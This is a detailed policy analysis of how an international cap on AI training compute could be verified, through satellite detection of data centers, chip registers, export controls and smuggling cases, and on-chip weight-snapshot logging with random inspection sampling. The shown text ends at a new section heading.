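The main public test of satellite detection used an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. From this result and the changes in cooling equipment, they conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

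There is little evidence for the exact boundary. If the classifier missed every site below 10 MW and the largest of these had 3.2 MW, the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so its boundary could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

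They do not report how many large sites the classifier recognised or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data center. The rate of such mistakes matters greatly in a search of a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, perhaps to find a handful of hidden sites. The verifier would then need other evidence to decide which leads to pursue.

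Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much patient research with public sources can find. Using its 2025 data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalogue covered sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, the catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The first figure counts chips and the second measures computing power, so they are not quite comparable, but coverage has clearly grown.

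The remaining half is not necessarily hidden. The catalogue mostly covers American sites, prioritizes the largest, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. By its own account, it is also missing many data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute.

The 46% figure also doesn't measure how well anyone could find a secret site, because the search normally starts from a public lead. For instance, Epoch's analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts do sometimes find sites from images alone. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

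### The size of site that a forbidden run needs

The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to repeat the Chinchilla run and to complete two larger runs. It assumes 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla, 40% utilisation, and one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Chinchilla | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | extensive cooling plant, generators, substation | 4 hours | 7 hours | 29 days |
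| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of building | 40 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 17 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 167 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | nothing distinctive | 2.9 years | 5 years | 495 years |

An operator could repeat Chinchilla in 17 days at a site that looks like many others. Gopher's training used 4,096 chips and drew only about 1.25 MW, almost the same as one of the sites that Clymer's classifier missed. If DeepMind had put those chips in a separate building, satellite images might well not have revealed its purpose.

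The lower the cap, the smaller the site needed to break it, and the harder that site is to see. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can be broken in a month at a site well below the size that satellites reliably reveal. At 10^25 FLOP, a month-long run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is right at the limit of what satellites reliably reveal. At 10^26 FLOP, it needs a 100 MW site, which is very hard to overlook unless it has been deliberately disguised.

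An operator could use a smaller site and train over a longer period. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, though algorithms improve so quickly that the operator might do better to wait and train a more efficient model. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost 16 years on the same chips, which is impractical. The bans that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose at that level are therefore the easiest to check from outside.

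Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same number of H100-equivalents needs less power and cooling. If satellites can still detect only sites above 10 MW, the amount of computing that fits below that limit will grow every year.

Short runs don't necessarily help an operator avoid detection, because satellite images show the building rather than the run. A 40-hour run to train a copy of Chinchilla could start and finish between two satellite passes, but the site takes much longer to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for some of the largest sites. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, so a verifier can discover a large site long before anyone trains a model there. The verifier gets much less warning if the operator puts the chips into an existing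 building.

### Deliberate concealment

The sizes above apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Wasil and colleagues expect that a determined state could weaken all of these signals, though they think heat from a large site is difficult to mask. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe the question as under-investigated. Their best evidence for an upper limit is sales records, which leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

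The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much compute China could secretly divert in Plan A, its scenario of a future agreement between the United States and China. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the result. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

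The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the project is discovered later. The estimate is far above Koopmanschap and Barten's range, partly because the scenario assumes that many more chips will be available in the future. The group writes that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, presents the same work more optimistically, emphasising that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because giant data centers are hard to hide and customer records lead to most of the other chips. For a compute cap, the missing 1.5% matters more, because a hidden cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in two days and 10^27 in less than three weeks.

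If these estimates are roughly right, observation from outside cannot guarantee compliance even with the highest proposed caps. It can still make violations riskier, especially if the verifier combines several methods. Suppose satellite images have a 50% chance of missing a hidden site and informants have a 40% chance. If the two failures are independent, both methods miss the site 20% of the time, so the chance of detection is 80%. But a state that hides a site will probably try to defeat both methods, so the real chance is likely to be lower.

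Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much better they could do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation.

### From seeing a site to knowing its use

Finding a data center doesn't tell a verifier what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that the sites in the catalogue may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models. Some of the chips may be doing scientific work instead. Neighbouring buildings may or may not be connected to each other, and it is often unclear who uses a site, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under secret contracts.

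The heat from a data center doesn't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. On 10,000 H100-equivalents, Chinchilla, which is permitted, takes 40 hours, and a forbidden run just over 10^24 FLOP takes about 70. The two can look identical from outside for the first 40 hours, and any activity after that may come from another permitted job. Instruments inside the building can better distinguish training from inference, but the operator has to allow them in.

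The largest sites are therefore the easiest to find, but whether they comply is the hardest to judge, because a run forbidden under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could take up just seven hours of a month's work on 100,000 H100-equivalents. A container with 100 H100-equivalents would need more than nine months for the same run, but hardly anyone would think to look at the container.

Nuclear inspectors use outside signals mainly to decide where to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess what states have declared and to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the search for undeclared sites also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have their own spies and satellites. Under a compute cap, a suspicious building could also justify a request for access. If the agreement limits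 computing power as well as training runs, as three of the four proposed caps do, an undeclared site larger than permitted might be a violation in itself. The verifier would then have to show what the building contains but not what it has been used for.

### The comparison with nuclear tests

Nuclear test ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

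Daley argues that neither number followed from seismology and that each side was making a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. Opponents of a full ban correctly pointed out that an explosion in a large enough cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Supporters replied that hiding a test this way would be difficult, and damaging if discovered. Daley expects the same argument about compute caps, with some critics treating every conceivable hidden data center as proof that no agreement can be verified.

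One option is to follow the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and prohibit only what the parties can check without entering each other's facilities. For AI, that would mean a cap of 10^26 FLOP or higher. Much smaller training runs would remain unrestricted, just as the treaty allowed hundreds of underground tests.

The comparison with nuclear test monitoring fails. A nuclear explosion is itself the forbidden act, and it sends a signal through the ground to instruments in other countries, while a training run sends no comparable signal. Better seismographs could also help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because the two are physically different events. A sharper satellite image will not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, because both are the same kind of physical event.

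An underground nuclear explosion of a given size produces the same signal every year, so a growing network of instruments can detect smaller and smaller tests. The site needed to train an AI model, however, shrinks as algorithms and chips improve, so the verifier's instruments have to improve just to keep up. On the other hand, the verifier has a chance to find a large data center before anyone uses it, whereas a seismograph registers a test only after it has happened.

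Daley sees another difference in what the parties stand to gain. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable. If a state believes that a lead in AI could become permanent, it has more reason to cheat and less reason to accept any remaining uncertainty.

Daley recommends copying one part of the experience with monitoring nuclear tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing detection methods, many of which later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is developing too fast for that schedule, so Daley proposes short rounds of trials in which government agencies, AI companies and independent scientists measure what each method can detect and how much secret information it reveals. These trials could begin unofficially, before any treaty negotiations.

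## Accounting for the chips

Observation from outside works worst for the small sites that matter most under a low cap. The verifier therefore also has to track chips from the factory onward. This would produce a register of each AI chip's serial number, owner and location.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and keeps another 1,000 in an undisclosed building. An inspector could examine every declared chip, find nothing wrong, and still not know about the other 1,000. A random sample would miss them too, because a chip that is missing from the register cannot be selected. Shavit leaves the register to a consortium of governments because no single verifier can monitor the whole supply chain.

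### From fabrication to scrap

The record would begin at the chip factory, or fab, which prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs that could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training in 2023. Inspectors could film the key machines continuously and count the wafers that leave. Some chips on every wafer are faulty, so the record has to include the rejects. If a fab suddenly reported far more rejects than usual, inspectors would want to see them.

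A secret fab would escape these checks, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. The verifier can also track where lithography machines go, since a new fab needs them and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones.

The next step is packaging, in which a company cuts up the wafer and joins each chip to its memory. Shavit worries that packaging is spread across more companies than fabrication is. He wants secure transport between sites and a rule that makes the last holder responsible for anything that goes missing. The problem is smaller than he suggests for frontier AI chips, because TSMC dominates the packaging method used for these chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative at comparable scale.

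The high-bandwidth memory allows an independent check, because only three companies make it and each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. If the three companies delivered eight million stacks for a chip that needs eight, that would be enough for one million chips. If the packaging firm reported only 900,000 finished chips, the verifier would have to ask what happened to the memory for the other 100,000.

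Server makers then build the chips into machines, and today's sales data are vague about where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, relies mainly on chipmakers' revenue. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be the server maker rather than the company that will run the chips. A register would require server makers to report which serial numbers went into each machine and who received it. Chips that had reached a server maker but were neither in stock nor in a delivered server would then show up as missing.

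At the final sale, the seller would record the buyer's name next to each chip's serial number. The verifier also needs to know who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts the rented chips as belonging to the cloud companies.

After that, the register depends on owners reporting every resale, move and breakdown. Selling a used server within a country doesn't automatically involve a factory or customs office, so inspectors would discover an unreported sale only when they came to look for the chip. Scrapping a chip must be proved by a witness or the physical remains, because otherwise an owner could report a working chip as scrapped. Shavit expects large losses by a single owner to be rare enough for the consortium to investigate each one.

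Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips can work however low the cap is, although a lower cap makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit to exceed it. They considered only whether tracking is technically feasible, not how the United States and China would check each other's factories. That is a large omission because Chinese companies also use Huawei's Ascend chips. A register that recorded only chips from TSMC could miss part of China's supply, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese fabs.

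### The chips that exist now

Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch AI's data. Of these, 15.7 million trace to a named company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known smaller firms and some unknown. Their estimate of roughly a million unaccounted-for chips assumes that further work could trace much of this remainder, but they give no calculation for the estimate.

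The figure of 20.2 million is given in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and 20.2 million would fit as a slightly later figure in that series. The stock has grown since then, as sales have continued. A register would need to record both the number of physical chips, because inspectors look for those, and their H100-equivalents, because the cap depends on computing power.

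The count is also much less precise than a register. Analysts trace chips to a company by assigning it a share of revenue, not by checking serial numbers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These five companies' inventories would therefore make up most of a chip register, and the verifier would spend most of its effort on chips owned by others.

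The data Epoch AI uses for these figures start in 2022 and exclude unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The Chinese total also excludes smuggled chips, which presumably still appear under the company that first bought them. It counts chips by the owner's nationality, so it includes those in a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

### What a gap in the register allows

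A million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. In principle they could repeat the Chinchilla run in 24 minutes and reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. However, they would have to be linked in one place, and a site of that size would draw about a gigawatt, which is very hard to hide.

An operator who wants to break a cap needs far fewer chips. The table shows how many chips would reach each proposed cap in a month, and what share that is of a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

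| Cap | H100-equivalents for a one-month run | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 million | 5% |

If a register covered 99% of the chip stock, the missing 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is too few for a month-long run at 10^27 FLOP but twice what a run at 10^26 requires. A month-long run at 10^24 would need only about 1,000, or one in every 20,000 of the stock.

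This is the worst case, because it assumes that one operator holds all the missing chips. But many of the errors would be clerical and spread over thousands of owners, none of whom could do much with the chips involved. The verifier should therefore care more about whether the errors cluster around one owner, reseller or country than about how many there are.

An incomplete register also weakens every later check, because an operator who has enough unregistered chips will use those for the forbidden run.

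### Confirming where a chip is

A register that is accurate on the day of a sale can be wrong a month later. The most direct check is for inspectors to visit, count the chips, read the serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. *Summary*, published by MIRI, where Scher works, notes that states could begin such visits almost immediately with existing technology, provided they agree to let the inspectors in. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges visits effective but too expensive to be routine. A video tour directed by an auditor is cheaper, but the owner can stage the tour or fake the video with AI.

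A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. For example, if a chip registered in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km of that server, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

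That precision is often enough for export controls, which mainly concern the country a chip is in. It is much less useful for a compute cap, because a chip moved from a declared data center to a secret one across town would still pass the location check. A server next door would help, since a reply within 0.1 milliseconds means the chip is at most 15 km away, but the chip's processing time alone can easily exceed 0.1 milliseconds.

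Avellar notes that the verifier also learns little from timing about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The signature proves only that whoever replied has the key. MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. The method may therefore catch ordinary smugglers but not a determined state. Avellar suggests using the method as a first check and sending inspectors or requesting a video when something looks wrong.

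Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could do part of this job. Operators install it on their servers, and it reports each chip's condition to Nvidia. According to The Decoder, it infers location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia can also check a signed measurement from the chip to confirm that nobody has altered its firmware. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100.

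On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitored just over 100,000 chips at the time, which is probably less than 1% of the world's stock. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites. It has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

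The requirement is a marked change, because an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The part of the software that runs on the customer's servers is open source, so outsiders can see what it collects. But under a treaty, a Chinese verifier would still have to trust Nvidia, an American company, to report the results for American chips honestly.

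### Export controls and smuggling

US export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips, already require some of the records that a register would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended these controls to chip factories and packaging firms. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that an approved company designed them.

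A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows those exceptions and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. It also covers remote use. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

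The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so US law now requires licences for some customers at about the scale of the lowest proposed ban. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can cover chips already installed if their use changes, and that exporters are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers. These records would help a verifier establish who uses a chip, which its serial number and location do not show.

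Congress may soon require tracking as well. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the government to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law as of early December 2026. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would be a start on a national register.

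Enforcement is much weaker than the rules suggest. Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve this. She proposes letting accredited private auditors do some of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Smuggling cases show how chips get lost under this system. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025 they had indicted three others over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. US authorities are also investigating whether chips reached China through the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre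 la ubicación de sus chips* (2026).

According to a senator's office cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, $100 million buys 2,500 chips. That many H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so one network could supply enough chips to exceed the lowest proposed cap.

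These figures are a poor guide to total losses. The charges are unproven, the value of a deal doesn't show how many chips arrived, and smugglers who weren't caught don't appear in court records. The cases are more useful for showing where chip accounting is weak. Lawmakers want to stop buyers from acquiring chips legally in one country and then diverting them to another. Stricter counting at the factory would not help with this, so the register has to keep tracking each chip after its first sale.

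A treaty might make this easier, since China currently has no reason to help enforce American export controls. If China joined an agreement that also limited the United States, it could at least open its customs and company records. But it would also have a new reason to leave some smuggled chips off its declaration.

### Chips sold before the register

If a register started now, millions of chips would already be in use. Most of these would enter it through declarations the parties make when they join the agreement. The verifier can compare the declarations with sales records. If invoices show that a company bought 50,000 chips and it declares 46,000, it has to account for the other 4,000. This works well for large cloud companies that buy directly from chipmakers, but badly for chips that have passed through several resellers.

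Consolidation, moving the chips into a smaller number of monitored sites, gives stronger evidence because inspectors can see and count each chip as it arrives. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes it. If older chips lack suitable security features and nobody can verify what they are doing, a monitored site can cut their power and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. However, with a limit as low as the draft treaty's 16 H100s, consolidation would disrupt many ordinary businesses and laboratories.

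In a buy-back, governments would pay owners to hand in old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of policies doesn't include it. A million used chips would cost $10 billion at an assumed $10,000 each, which seems manageable for a treaty between large states. A buy-back would probably attract small owners who would rather sell than deal with inspections. It would do little to stop a government from hiding chips to train a forbidden model, since the chips would be worth more to that government than any likely price.

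None of these measures finds a chip that its owner is hiding. But if the register covers all new production, the hidden stock can no longer grow, and the search becomes a single large task at the start of the agreement. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them, which is true if the aim is to monitor the frontier. Under a fixed cap, however, a hidden H100 remains as useful for reaching the cap as it ever was, no matter how fast newer chips are.

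## Logging chip activity and sampling the chips

A register shows which chips exist and who owns them, but not what they have been used for. Shavit proposes that each chip keep a sparse record of its work, and that inspectors read the records from a random sample of chips. The sample can be fairly small, because a large training run leaves traces on nearly every chip that takes part, and inspectors need to find only one of those chips.

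### What the chip records

While a large model trains, each chip holds one part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it after every gradient step. The chip's memory therefore always contains the latest result of the run. At random moments, the firmware would take a weight snapshot in four steps:

1. It interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the shard to the server's ordinary processor (the host CPU), which saves the copy in the operator's own storage.
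3. It computes a hash of the shard.
4. It writes the hash to a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs the hash with the chip's secret key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and the chip resumes work only after receiving an acknowledgement.

Storing the hash on the chip suits data centers that have no connection to the outside world.

The weights are worth recording because they depend on the run's whole history, including the code, the random starting values and the order of the data. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs practically never produce the same one by chance. A counter of operations would be simpler, but it would show only how much computation the chip had done, not which run it was for. The verifier can demand the weights behind a hash, and the operator can't substitute others because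 their hash would not match. The operator then has to show which training run produced them.

The firmware has to take snapshots at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load the weights of a permitted model just before each one. Shavit also considers letting a central server trigger the snapshots, which would allow fewer of them, but the operator might notice the signal and swap the weights before passing it on to the chip.

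The firmware has to be signed because the operator could otherwise install a version that logs nothing. Secure boot, which many chips already have, prevents a chip from running firmware without a valid signature. The chipmaker would sign only versions that take snapshots. NVIDIA once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

Signing the firmware still leaves two gaps. The chipmaker has already signed older versions that don't log activity, so the chip must refuse to go back to them. An operator could also run old firmware for months and update it just before an inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to send signed messages in the months before the inspection confirming which firmware it is running, a process called remote attestation.

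Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that the right firmware stayed in place between such checks. An on-chip counter could advance whenever the chip ran without approved firmware, or the verifier could request attestation at random times. Electricity meters could confirm that the chip had not been switched off and restarted. The chip could also count its log entries in storage that cannot be rolled back, so that a deleted entry would leave a gap.

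### What an inspector does

The operator would regularly report all the hashes its chips had logged, along with a hashed training transcript for each. Only then would the verifier choose which chips to examine. An inspector would check three things on each one:

- **Identity.** The serial number must match the one the verifier selected, which also confirms that the operator still has the chip.
- **Log.** The hashes on the chip must match the ones the operator reported.
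- **Tampering.** The parts that enforce signed firmware and protect the log must be intact.

Inspectors can do this at the data center, which is cheaper if it houses several of the selected chips. The operator can also remove the servers' storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which may suit a company that doesn't want a rival's inspectors in its building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends inspections at short notice and random times, and cameras in data centers, in warehouses and on the vehicles that carry chips between them.

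If an operator leaves the logging on during a forbidden run, an inspector may find a snapshot from it. The operator could disable the logging, but most ways of defeating a chip's defences leave physical damage that is very hard to hide. Shavit relies on inspectors finding this damage because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its defences.

### How many chips to inspect

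The number of inspections depends on eight quantities:

- H, the threshold in FLOP above which a run breaks the rule
- a, the FLOP one chip performs in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips the operator owns
- f, the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- Tm, the monitoring period, which is the number of days between rounds of inspections
- p, the detection probability the verifier wants
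- s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(*a*T) chips, where *a* is the maximum number of FLOP one chip can perform per day. If the verifier picks one of the operator's C chips at random, the probability that the chip took part in the run is at least H/(*a*TC).

The chip must also have taken a snapshot. Snapshots happen independently at an average rate of f per day, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The probability that a chip takes none in Tm days is e^(−f·Tm), and the probability that it takes at least one is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

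q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)).

The run lasts T/Tm monitoring periods, so the verifier carries out sT/Tm inspections in total. The probability that every one of them misses is (1 − q)^(sT/Tm), and the verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T).

For Chinchilla, H is 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 running at its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run takes about 6,670 chip-days, or 18.3 chips running for a year. Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1) and that the monitoring period is 30 days, in which 95% of the chips take at least one snapshot.

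If the operator owns 1,000 chips, each inspection has a 1.7% chance of finding evidence, so the verifier needs 132 inspections a year, or about 11 a month, to detect the run with 90% probability. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, the same 18 chips are harder to find, and the verifier needs about 13,300 inspections a year. In both cases, the number of inspections a year is about 13% of the number of chips the operator owns.

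These figures match the table in Shavit's paper. The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but 30 days is the monitoring period. The table's figures for 1,000 chips can be reproduced only if T is 365 days.

When a run uses a small share of the operator's chips, the formula has a simple approximation. For 90% detection and one snapshot every ten days,

s ≈ 2.4 × aC·Tm/H.

aC·Tm is the most computation that all the operator's chips could perform in one monitoring period. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete 450 runs of Chinchilla's size in 30 days, so the verifier has to inspect about 2.4 × 450, or roughly 1,090, chips in that time.

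### How the number changes

The table changes one assumption at a time for an operator with 100,000 chips.

| Assumption changed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| None (Chinchilla, H100s at peak, 90% detection) | 13,300 |
| Chips run at 40% utilisation | 5,300 |
| Chips 4.5 times as fast | 60,000 |
| 99% detection | 26,500 |
| 50% detection | 4,000 |
| One snapshot every 50 days | 27,900 |
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 760 |
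| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | 75 |

At lower utilisation, the run occupies 46 chips instead of 18, so the verifier probably needs less than half the number of inspections Shavit gives.

Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip, the successor to the Blackwell generation, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. This is about four times the H100's rate and would raise the number of inspections to 53,000 a year. For 8-bit numbers the rate is 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so if an operator could do the whole run in that format, the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year, or more than two per chip on average.

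An operator that replaced its H100s with Rubins would probably buy fewer of them, though. The approximation depends on the operator's total computing power, a × C, and not on how many chips supply it. At their 16-bit rates, 25,000 Rubins require the same 13,300 inspections as 100,000 H100s, which is 53% of the Rubins but only 13% of the H100s. If the threshold stays fixed, doubling the operator's total computing power doubles the number of inspections.

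The threshold matters far more than any of these factors. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 3,170 H100s for a year even at peak throughput. That is 3% of the operator's chips, so the verifier needs only about 75 inspections a year to find it, which one small team could do. To find a run of Chinchilla's size, inspectors would have to examine more than 36 chips a day at this one operator.

Near-certain detection also takes fairly few extra inspections at a high threshold. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections at any threshold, but at 10^26 FLOP the increase is from about 75 to 150 a year.

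### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

A snapshot shows a violation only if it was taken after the run passed the threshold of H FLOP, because the operator could have stopped the run at any earlier point. If the run stops just above H, almost none of its chip time produces such snapshots. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, whose second half contains at least H FLOP of work during which a snapshot would show the violation. The T in the formula is the duration of that second half.

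With H set at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the 90% guarantee thus applies to runs of about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP (2H). Smaller violations are less likely to be detected. If the run continues at the same pace, the probability of missing it is roughly 0.1^x, where x is the excess over H divided by H. The verifier would therefore detect a run of 1.5H about 68% of the time and a run of 1.1H about 21% of the time.

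The remedy is to set H in the formula to half the legal cap, which doubles the number of inspections. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP and an operator with 100,000 H100s, the number would rise from about 7,600 a year to 15,300. The verifier would then also find snapshots from legal runs that used between half the cap and the full cap, and would have to check their transcripts before concluding anything. To stop a forbidden run before it finishes, a verifier can set H to an even smaller fraction of the cap and inspect chips continuously.

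### Longer runs and wider runs

Using fewer chips for longer barely reduces an operator's chance of being caught. If the operator runs Chinchilla on nine chips for two years instead of 18 for one, each inspection is half as likely to find a chip used in the run, but the verifier carries out twice as many inspections before the run ends. For an operator with 1,000 chips, the detection probability falls from 90% to 89.8% at worst, however long the run takes.

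Stretching a run lowers the probability of detection more when the original run uses a large share of the chips. If it uses 20% of them, the probability falls from 90% to about 87%. Shavit tested runs up to 100 times longer and found that the probability always fell by less than 5%. This result assumes that the verifier keeps inspecting at the same rate throughout, so the agreement must last at least as long as the run.

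Using more chips for less time also fails to hide a training run, because the total chip time stays the same and so does the expected number of snapshots. Chinchilla's 6,670 chip-days produce about 667 snapshots. If the run uses 222 chips for 30 days, about 211 of them take at least one snapshot, and many take several. If it uses 6,670 chips for one day, about 630 take at least one.

The one-day run is easier to detect because it leaves evidence on three times as many chips. With 1,090 inspections in the month, the verifier would find the 30-day run 90% of the time and the one-day run 99.9% of the time. This holds as long as the hashes stay on the chips after the run, so that an inspector can still read them weeks later.

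The operator therefore gains little from changing the run's length or width. The formula also assumes that every chip either logged honestly or shows visible signs of tampering, and it is much more vulnerable to a failure of that assumption.

### Attacks on the chip

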